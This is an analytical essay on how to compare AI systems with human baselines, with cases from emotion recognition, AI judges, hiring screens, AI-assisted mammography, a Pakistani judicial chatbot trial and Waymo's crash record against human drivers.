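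Suppose that an employee is angry 5% of the time, scowls 30% of the time when angry, and scowls 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps when concentrating. Software that spots every scowl and reports anger will be right about only 24% of them:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.05} = 0.24$$

A better camera would not improve this figure. The employer would need other information, such as what had just happened to the employee.

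The software may also inherit people's mistakes. Developers usually train it on photographs that people have labeled "angry" or "happy" without knowing how the person in the picture felt. The software then learns to predict what an onlooker would say. Suppose that onlooker *i* rates how angry a face is:

$$J_i = T + B + e_i$$

Here T is the person's true level of anger, B is the error that onlookers share about that face, and e is the onlooker's own noise. Software that learns from thousands of onlookers averages out e but keeps B. This can be a real gain when B is small, which may be why Goldberg's copies of psychologists and the hiring tool that Avery and colleagues tested could do better than people. When B is large, the software learns to make the onlookers' shared mistake very consistently.

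In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial programs that rate emotions in faces. One of them rated Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. People show a similar bias in experiments, so the program may have learned it from human labels, though testing the program from outside cannot confirm this.

Inferring character from a face raises the same problems in a worse form. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a program could tell criminals from other men with almost 90% accuracy, using identity photographs from China. Critics noticed that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly, so the program may have learned to detect a smile. Its labels also came from the authorities, who had convicted some of the men and listed others as suspects. If police and courts are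 more suspicious of certain faces, a program trained on their decisions will learn the same bias and score well for agreeing with them.

A further danger comes from using one system everywhere. Suppose that each of ten employers wrongly rejects a good applicant 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten reject the same applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same software and it makes the same mistake about an applicant each time, the chance is 30%. The total number of wrong rejections is the same, but with shared software they all fall on the same people, who are rejected by all ten employers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can also make the firms' hiring worse overall, even when it is more accurate than any one firm's own method.

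Human errors only partly cancel out, because people share prejudices. And when a single program makes the same error everywhere, one fix corrects it for everybody, which is much easier than retraining thousands of interviewers. But somebody has to look for the error, and an employer who never sees the rejected applicants again has little reason to.

HireVue, which sells video interviews, is the best-known company to stop analyzing applicants' facial expressions. It announced in 2021 that it had done so because its research showed that the analysis no longer added much to what it learned from applicants' words.

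The European Union went further in its AI Act, which bans systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One reason given in the preamble is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems. In other settings, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high risk, and so subject to requirements for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Recruitment software that infers personality from a face is also high risk. The Act also bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality traits.

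The Act restricts the software but leaves a manager free to read the same faces. This difference is hard to defend on accuracy alone, since the manager uses the same poor cue. Scale is a better reason, because a popular program's bad guesses affect every company that buys it, while one manager's bad guesses affect one team.

### A war crimes appeal

Judging involves more than predicting what people will do, so it tests AI on a wider range of abilities. Some judges already consult language models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked one whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that these models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

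Posner and Saran compared AI with real judges by reusing an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had published in 2016. In that experiment, 31 US federal judges had to uphold or reverse a military leader's conviction for aiding war crimes, in an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. Some judges received an earlier ruling that this proof was not required, which supported the conviction, and others received a ruling that it was.

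The researchers also varied the defendant, who was either a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. These facts had no obvious bearing on the legal question, but the judges were more likely to uphold the unsympathetic defendant's conviction. The earlier ruling had no significant effect on their decisions.

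Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the case 100 times. Unlike the judges, it tended to follow the earlier ruling, and sympathy for the defendant made no significant difference. The gap was largest when the ruling supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic: the model upheld the conviction all 25 times, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Spamann and Klöhn later tested law students, who behaved much like the model.

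The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so only about eight judges saw each one. GPT-4o also couldn't take in the longest documents and worked from summaries, which may have left out details that aroused sympathy. Posner and Saran tried four newer models, at two settings each, that could read everything. Sympathy affected the decision in four of the eight set-ups, and in one of these the model was harsher on the sympathetic man.

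### A car accident and a cap on damages

The second experiment used a much more ordinary case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 federal judges which state's law applied to a car accident. A woman was badly hurt while her friend was driving, and a court put her pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover the full amount, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

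Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, where courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, where courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. In every version, the accident happened in one of the two states and the friends lived in the other.

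*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that GPT-5, given the same materials, followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on the judges or the model. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but some older models did much worse.

One of those models, GPT-4.1, scored 50%, almost the same as the judges, but it made the same error repeatedly. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where the friends lived. If courts had relied on GPT-4.1, every accident victim in Wyoming would have had the wrong law applied to her case, while human judges would have applied the right law in many of those cases.

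### Error, mercy or good sense

The finding that the judges followed the law only 52% of the time depends on what counts as following it. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer. One judge who applied it chose Kansas law, noting that the friends had rented the car in Kansas and that the woman had been treated there. Both facts are sensible to consider under a standard about relationships.

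Averaging Posner and Saran's results for the eight versions of the case shows where the judges departed from the expected answer. The figures are rough because each version had only about eight judges.

| Share of judges who gave the expected answer | When it was to cap damages | When it was not to cap damages |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 67% | 88% |
| South Dakota (looser standard) | 26% | 64% |

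GPT-5 scored 100% in all four cells. The judges' scores were furthest below this where the law gave them discretion and the expected answer would have cost the victim $500,000. They seem to have disliked the cap on damages, and on this reading many of them were trying to reach a just result for a badly injured woman. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, including the Kansas court in 2019, after the experiment.

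But that motive can't explain the right-hand column. About a third of the judges in South Dakota, and one in eight in Wyoming, applied the cap when the expected answer was not to. South Dakota's standard may excuse some of the judges there. In Wyoming the rule was clear and breaking it hurt the victim, so those decisions look like plain mistakes. Posner and Saran say the most common factual error was getting the woman's home state wrong. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they might make fewer such errors in a real court.

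Mercy is also a doubtful explanation of the war crimes decisions. A defendant's remorse has no bearing on whether an offense requires "specific direction," and courts usually consider it at sentencing. The sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the judges may have been reacting partly to nationality. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A higher court can review mercy that a judge admits to, but it will have trouble detecting mercy or prejudice when the judge gives only ordinary legal reasons.

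Posner and Saran acknowledge that lawmakers can't foresee every case, and that a judge who bends a rule may prevent a result nobody would defend. They also argue that since GPT-4o decided like the students, anyone who thinks it judges better than professionals must think that students do too. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School reported.

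This argument is weaker than it seems. Students might be better than judges at applying a precedent in a written exercise but worse at running a trial or recognizing when a witness is lying. If so, a model that resembles students in the exercise may share their strength without their other weaknesses. The comparison does show that following the law in an experiment is a small part of being a good judge.

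Another study, Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested whether models can weigh a rule against fairness. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions, people balanced law and justice, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them only somewhat less rigid.

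Ori Katz found something similar in contracts, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*. People sometimes gave up their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party was in real hardship, but GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

The models' decisions also varied far less than people's. This consistency benefits litigants who want similar cases treated alike. But if a model follows whichever instruction it receives, whoever writes the instruction decides in advance how much mercy every later defendant will get.

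Posner and Saran suspect that models are strict because they learn from what judges write. Published opinions present decisions as following from the law, even when something else influenced the judge. If that is right, the models learned the judges' official reasoning but not the habits behind it, good or bad.

### AI judges and skilled advocates

GPT-5 got its perfect score on a question to which the researchers had assigned a right answer. Courts also have to decide cases on which experts disagree, and AI judges look much less consistent in those cases.

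*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment using 15 real appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 short arguments, covering both sides of each case. Twenty AI judges then read the facts and one argument from each side and picked a winner. Some of these judges were the same model given more or less time to reason. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random and ran 24,000 trials.

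If only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from this for each pair of advocates:

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 0.25. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, averaged over all pairs, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of its trials against the weakest.

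The lower figures slightly exaggerate the effect. The formula counts any imbalance, so with about 100 trials per pair, a judge choosing at random would still seem to favor the "stronger" advocate about 54% of the time. But the effect was statistically significant for every judge, and the higher figures are far above what chance could produce.

The order of the arguments also affected the AI judges' verdicts, though it should not have. When Suttle and Lillis swapped which side came first, the judges changed their verdicts in 11% to 58% of trials. The large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic changed their verdicts least often, in 11% to 18% of trials.

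Being open to persuasion is partly a virtue, because a good judge responds to arguments. Some of the effect may have come from better legal points. In all eight comparisons, advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often than identical advocates without one, though usually by a small margin. A model can also score low on persuadability because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, rather than because it judges independently. This is probably why some small models seemed hard to persuade when they heard both sides but changed their answer most of the time when they heard only the opposing side.

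Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”* states the result more strongly than Suttle and Lillis do in their paper. They say there is no "correct" amount of persuadability, and they did not test human judges. Their only human comparison involved two law graduates, who chose the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side. The graduates agreed on just 100 of 180 pairs. Like the AI judges, both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest. The AI judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last.

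In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) acknowledges that nobody knows whether these models are easier or harder to sway than human judges. He worries that persuadable judges favor whoever can afford the best advocate. That is a serious concern about AI judges, but people who pay a lot for a good barrister presumably expect human judges to be persuadable too. Weak performance by either AI or people doesn't show that the other does better. To compare them, researchers would have to give human judges the same 15 cases, with the same arguments in both orders.

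## Which human should AI be compared with?

Any comparison of people with AI needs a human baseline, which is the human performance the AI has to match or beat. If researchers gave Suttle and Lillis's 15 appeals to human judges, the result would depend on which judges they asked. Experienced appeal judges with a month to think might resist a clever advocate better than tired trial judges with an hour.

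In *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) points out that people choose the human baseline inconsistently. Researchers who test AI compare it with real people, but in debates about whether AI should replace doctors, people tend to picture an excellent doctor with a warm bedside manner.

Collins's example is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, who took 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit and put them to ChatGPT 3.5. Raters judged 78% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the doctors', and 45% empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. One doctor had told someone from a family of vaccine opponents to see a general practitioner, who would "sort you out bro." Collins found that the doctors' answers averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211.

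These results would help someone choose between Reddit and a chatbot. They are weak evidence about doctors in a clinic, who can examine the patient and are not answering strangers online. The objection from human ability usually errs in the other direction, by comparing AI with unusually capable people. Roberts's judge, who notices a fleeting break in eye contact, is close to an ideal, and Chida's supervisor was an experienced doctor on a good day.

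### Seven baselines

The table lists seven human baselines and a question that each one fits.

| Human baseline | Who that is | Question it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal expert | Someone who misses nothing and never gets tired | What should anyone doing this work aim for? |
| Best real expert | The top performer among real people | Could AI get more out of the same information? |
| Average practitioner | The average of the people who do the work now | Would replacing all of them improve results overall? |
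| Competent practitioner | Someone who meets the standard that the law sets | Should a regulator license the AI? |
| Person actually available | Whoever can help in time and at a price the user can pay | Should this user turn to AI now? |
| People using their best procedure | For example, interviewers with a script and a scoring scale | Would a better procedure help more than AI? |
| People assisted by AI | Someone who sees the AI's output before deciding | Should a person stay involved? |

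Nobody can hire the ideal expert, so falling short of one is no reason to reject AI. The ideal still helps us decide what to measure. Chida's story, for instance, is a good reason to check whether patients leave an AI consultation without mentioning what really worries them, even if many human consultations end that way too.

The best real expert is often the wrong baseline. McNeilly's *Stop Complaining AI Isn't Perfect* describes a panel on higher education where a professor worried about no longer being able to tell students' essays from AI's. Another panelist dismissed the worry because AI would never write like Shakespeare. But the professor's students don't write like Shakespeare either, so an AI that writes as well as a typical student is enough to cause the problem.

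The best expert is the right comparison for someone trying to improve the AI. If one radiologist reliably finds tumors that a program misses, the scans must contain information that the program fails to use.

### The average human and the available one

Jakob Nielsen, who studies how people use software, argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* (2023) that the baseline should be the average practitioner. He proposes choosing a measure of quality and using it to rate both the AI and the people who normally do the task. The AI passes if it beats the human average. Most people who need help get an average practitioner, he argues, so insisting that AI beat the best one would leave them worse off.

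He would accept driverless cars killing about 3,000 Americans a year if they replaced drivers who kill about 43,000. He got the lower number by assuming that an early finding about injury claims would also hold for deaths. He admitted this was uncertain, but the principle doesn't depend on the exact number.

Nielsen's test suits a decision about replacing everyone who does a job, but it relies on an average, which can hide who gains and who loses. Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of all patients correctly. An AI system correctly diagnoses only 60% of a group that makes up a tenth of patients, but 93% of the rest. The system averages about 90% and passes, though it is much worse for that group. A hospital that checked the results for each group could use the system for most patients and send the others to doctors.

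In *The Best Available Human Standard* (One Useful Thing, 2023), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asks whether the best AI available to a user would do a better job than "the best available human that is actually able to help" that user. An experienced co-founder will give a new entrepreneur better advice than a chatbot, but most new entrepreneurs don't have an experienced co-founder. Mollick adds that many people have no human available to help them.

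He had only "hints and intuitions" that AI met his standard in business advice and coaching, and in 2023 he didn't think it could yet do education, health care or mental health care well or safely. McNeilly, who recommends almost the same standard, asked AI for help when his homeowners' association was arguing about how to split the cost of repaving a road, because a lawyer would have charged him about as much as the paving. For a high-stakes problem, he would still want an excellent lawyer.

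The available human matters most when help is scarce. Suppose that a clinic's doctor treats 90% of patients correctly but can see only 60 of every 100 in time. Of the 40 who miss out, 30% find the right treatment by themselves. An AI system would treat 80% correctly and could see everyone. The share of patients who get the right treatment is then:

$$\text{Doctor only: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

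$$\text{AI only: } 0.80$$

$$\text{Doctor first, then AI: } 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.86$$

AI compares poorly with the doctor, who is right 90% of the time. But the clinic's current accuracy is only 66% if we count the patients it never sees. The clinic does best by offering AI only to the patients the doctor can't reach.

The result depends partly on the 30%, which people tend to forget. Someone with no doctor can still search the internet or ask a relative. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people who did that were as accurate as people who consulted a language model. Even where no expert is available, a test of AI has to measure how people manage on their own.

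Who is available is also partly a choice. A health service that hires too few doctors lowers the baseline, which makes AI look better. Mollick's standard is right for a patient who needs help tonight, but a government planning for the next ten years should also compare AI with the extra doctors it could train for the same money.

### An AI screen in hiring

In hiring, the same AI system can do better than one human baseline and worse than another. Suppose an AI screen has a validity of 0.30, a number chosen only for illustration. The table compares it with Sackett and colleagues' estimates for the two kinds of interview, using the same bell-curve assumptions as before.

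| Method | Validity | Better of two applicants scores higher | Average performance of the top scorer among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | 61st percentile |
| AI screen (hypothetical) | 0.30 | 60% | 68th percentile |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 74th percentile |

An employer who replaced unstructured interviews with the screen would choose better people, but one who replaced structured interviews with it would choose worse people. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the screen "beats human interviewers," and the claim would mislead an employer who already uses structured interviews.

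Even the first employer may have a better option than the AI screen. The screen would improve on current practice, but structuring the interviews would raise validity by twice as much. But an employer with 2,000 applicants can't give each of them a structured interview. For most of them, the alternative to the screen is a recruiter who skims their resume, and the employer would need to know how well that works.

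The second employer may also have a use for the screen, because a weaker method can add information to a stronger one. Suppose that the screen's scores correlate at 0.20 with the structured interview's. The best weighted sum of the two then has a validity of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30^2 + 0.42^2 - 2 \times 0.30 \times 0.42 \times 0.20}{1 - 0.20^2}} \approx 0.47$$

That is better than the interview alone. The employer would be wrong to replace its interviewers with the screen but might be right to use both, as long as a fixed rule combines the scores.

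### Radiologists with AI

In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) used this double reading as their baseline in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to double reading or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. The AI also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers.

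The AI-supported readers detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading. Both groups cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This is a strong result because the baseline was demanding. Having two trained readers is much better than having one, and it was Sweden's current practice, so the trial compared AI support with what it would replace.

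The detection rates come from two counts per 1,000 women: the cancers that readers found at screening, and the "interval" cancers that they missed and that came to light before the next screening or within two years:

$$\text{With AI: } \frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 0.805 \qquad \text{Without: } \frac{5.0}{5.0 + 1.76} \approx 0.74$$

Most of the improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The drop in interval cancers, from 1.76 to 1.55, could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been slow-growing and would not have caused trouble for years, if ever. But detection improved for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the AI mostly found harmless ones.

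Other countries would need other comparisons. The Korean study AI-STREAM took place in a program where one radiologist reads each scan, so it compared a radiologist using AI with a radiologist alone. ScreenTrustCAD compared several arrangements with the same two-reader standard. The table shows how many cancers each arrangement found relative to its baseline.

| Study | Human baseline | Arrangement with AI | Cancers found |
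|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues' trial | Two radiologists | One or two radiologists, with AI support | 29% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | 4% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists | AI alone | 2% fewer |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist | One radiologist, with AI support | 14% more |

The reviewers calculated a combined result for the three studies but advised against using it because the studies "asked different questions." The two ScreenTrustCAD results are statistically close to a tie with the baseline. A tie is a success if the arrangement uses one fewer radiologist, but it would be a disappointment if the arrangement kept both and added AI.

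The term "AI alone" also needs care. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ScreenTrustCAD sent scans with a high enough AI score to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither of the usual readers had picked them out. The AI selected suspicious scans on its own, but radiologists still discussed them afterwards.

An organization deciding whether to keep a person involved needs results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Suppose the person is correct 70% of the time, the AI 85% and the two together 80%. A trial that compared only assisted and unassisted people would show a gain of 10 percentage points, but not that the AI would have done better alone. Gommers and colleagues did not test AI alone, so their trial shows that radiologists benefit from AI, but not how much they add to what it could do without them.

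### Judges with AI

The same gap affects the largest trial of AI in courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani laws and rulings. They randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups: 1,197 got the chatbot and a course on how to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

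Access to JudgeGPT without the right training had little effect on the judges' habits. Judges who were taught to use it sent about 212 prompts each, while those who got it with the general course sent about 25. "A judge assisted by AI" can therefore describe very different levels of use, and a trial that only gave judges access would have tested a much weaker form of assistance.

Districts with more judges who had both the chatbot and the matching course resolved more cases. In a district where they made up about 20% of judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly relative to the number of cases, though that result is only suggestive.

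The gain in cases is less certain than one would expect from a trial of this size. Court records were available only for whole districts, so Mehmood and colleagues had to compare districts with more trained judges to those with fewer. Because judges volunteered for the study, districts with many volunteers could have been improving for other reasons. The estimate did pass several checks, including leaving out each region in turn.

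The size of the effect is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3%, each of them must have resolved about 30% more cases:

$$\frac{6.3\%}{0.20} \approx 32\%$$

That is a lot to expect from a chatbot when judges with the matching course opened it about 60 times each, on average, over 40 weeks. Something else may have caused some of the increase, or the true effect may be smaller.

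Mehmood and colleagues also checked for a loss of quality by having a GPT model compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the trial began. It preferred the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and the matching course, and in 42% for judges without the chatbot. A language model might favor writing that another language model helped with, but two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinions were which together agreed with its choices 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

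The trial compared assisted judges with unassisted ones. In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to do something close to judging, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning with little guidance. The trial can't show whether the judges improved on JudgeGPT's output, because no group of cases went to the AI alone.

The comparison with unassisted judges still made sense for Pakistan. The country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. A person waiting for a judgment there may gain more from a faster judge than from a slightly more accurate one. A country with short queues would have to weigh speed and quality differently.

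### All drivers or careful ones

Driverless cars have a longer safety record than AI judges, and people measure it against more than one kind of driver. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, compares its cars with all the human drivers in the areas where it operates. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

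An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, supports the general picture. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would normally report to the police. The cars did not use freeways in that period and often drove without passengers, so there were fewer people who could be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

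The human crash rate varies a great deal from place to place. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% lower than the human rate there but only 66% lower than the human rate in Phoenix. Waymo compares its cars with local drivers and adjusts for which parts of a city the cars visit most, so that the cars and the human drivers face similar roads.

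"All drivers" includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it uses this baseline to measure its effect on the "status quo." That is the right baseline for a city deciding whether more robotaxis would make its streets safer, as long as robotaxis replace a typical mix of drivers. But many robotaxis probably replace taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who may be better or worse than average. Waymo would like to compare its cars with these drivers but knows of no public data good enough to do so.

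A simple example shows how much the mix can matter. Suppose that attentive, sober drivers cover 90% of all miles and crash twice per million miles, while everyone else crashes 20 times per million. The average is

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 20 = 3.8$$

A driverless car that crashed 3 times per million miles would crash 21% less often than the average driver but 50% more often than an attentive one. It would save lives if it took drunk people home, but more people would die if it replaced careful commuters.

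Waymo's injury record is so far ahead of the average driver's that an attentive driver would have to crash less than a fifth as often as average to match it. Attention alone seems unlikely to achieve that, since careless drivers also hit careful ones, but nobody has measured it. Researchers would need to know how many miles people drive while attentive and sober, and no one records this.

Waymo therefore uses a computer model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how the company used it as a pass mark in tests. The model's response time follows a straight line fitted to the behavior of real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

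$$T_{\text{response}} = a + b \times T_{\text{ramp-up}}$$

The last term is the "ramp-up" time, roughly how long the danger takes to become obvious. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, which gives a driver who reacts faster, much like choosing a higher percentile of the population. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, adds that the imaginary driver can steer as well as brake.

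Waymo used a model of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, and according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the police did not report any injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, whereas by the model's estimate a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

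This comparison begins when the child comes into view, so it rewards quick reactions but not caution beforehand. The difference is important here. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over any given distance. The Waymo car's braking reduced it by at least

$$17^2 - 6^2 = 253 \approx 15.9^2$$

The same braking would have stopped a car traveling at just under 16 mph before it reached the child. A human with slower reactions would have needed to be driving even more slowly, but a careful driver who saw a double-parked SUV outside a school might have been doing so. The comparison therefore depends on whether the human driver is careful as well as attentive. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, the federal road safety agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and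 the children nearby.

### Whether to demand more of AI than of people

British law uses the careful driver as a minimum standard. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims. The first, which concerns what a regulator should license, is that self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." The second is that roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them.

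The imaginary car that crashes 3 times per million miles could meet the second aim but not the first. The reverse could happen if very safe robotaxis were so cheap that people took them instead of trains, greatly increasing traffic.

Some people see standards like these as unfair to AI. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people had expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause. McNeilly calls it a double standard to excuse human mistakes because "everyone is human" and then reject AI for making any.

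They are right about perfection, but a regulator can require better than average driving without requiring perfection. The UK government pointed out in an earlier consultation that the law already holds human drivers to the standard of a competent and careful driver, who is safer than the average one. Many people fall short of this standard, and the law may punish them for it, but it doesn't lower the standard to match. Holding a self-driving car to the same standard therefore treats it the same way as a human driver.

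Another argument for a high standard is that a driving license covers one person, while approval of a driving system covers every car that uses it. A single fault would affect all of those cars, as with shared hiring software.

A regulator also has to allow for uncertainty. The IIHS result depended on 64 crashes, so the true reduction could be roughly 59% to 75%. In Austin, where Waymo had driven the least, its cars crashed slightly more often than people did, probably by chance. A system that seemed only 5% better than people on that much evidence might well be worse. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, also told the government that a comparison with all drivers may hide important differences, because human driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Even Waymo says that beating the human crash rate doesn't establish that its cars are "safe enough," and it uses a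 separate process to decide when to release new software.

The strongest argument against demanding a large margin of safety is that people may be harmed during the wait. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region, and that driverless cars could already prevent 20% of those deaths. If the regulator holds the cars back for five years until they can prevent 80%, 1,000 people will die who could have lived. The delay might still be justified if an early disaster would turn the public against the technology for even longer. But a regulator who demands a large margin should estimate the harm from waiting, which is greatest where people perform worst.

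McNeilly makes an exception to his standard for high-stakes work such as air safety, nuclear power and criminal sentencing, where he thinks people should aim for perfection and perhaps have humans and AI check each other. The exception makes sense for air travel, which is already so safe that a new system could easily make it worse. But high stakes are a reason to want fewer mistakes from humans as well as AI, so the exception is less convincing for sentencing, where human judges disagree with each other and often can't tell who is sorry.

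## Measuring people and AI on equal terms

Even after researchers have decided which people to compare with AI, small choices in the test can decide who wins. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 AI models and human volunteers on 960 questions about pictures. When people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, 13 of the models beat them, but only 6 did when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked.

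Most published comparisons don't say which kind of test people took. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests like these and found that 52 had no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. The published human score on one test was 99%, but people averaged 61% on a sample of its questions under the easiest conditions Kang and colleagues used. Guessing would give 50%. The test asks about small details in large images, and Kang and colleagues didn't let people zoom in.

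Tools and information matter as much as time. A doctor without reference books is at a disadvantage, and so is a model that gets only a written summary of a patient the doctor has examined. A fair comparison depends on its purpose. Researchers should give both the same material if they want to learn which reasons better, but if they want to help a hospital choose between them, they should give each whatever it would have at work.

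### Who takes the test

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of general-purpose AI models and found that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, or in effect gave people and AI different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that the review also found studies that recruited whoever was easy to recruit, and studies that reported scores without a margin of error.

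The margin of error can be very large when a human baseline comes from only a few people. Suppose that three doctors score 70%, 80% and 90% on a test. Their average is 80%, but the usual 95% margin is about 25 points either way. We could conclude almost nothing about whether an AI system that scored 85% is better than doctors in general.

Two proposals from 2026 try to settle which people AI should be compared with. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and AI would get the same tasks, instructions and tools. A profile would then show what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms at each of ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.

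Romero and colleagues want a scale that covers everyone in the world. They rate a question's difficulty by the share *p* of the world's population who would answer it correctly:

$$L = -\log_B p$$

If B is 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world, so Romero and colleagues took results from existing tests and used a language model to estimate how everyone else would have done. They checked the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of everyone who took the same test, and the best version made only small errors. But much of the data comes from schoolchildren, so this check provides little evidence of how well the method predicts the answers of a 60-year-old who left school at 12.

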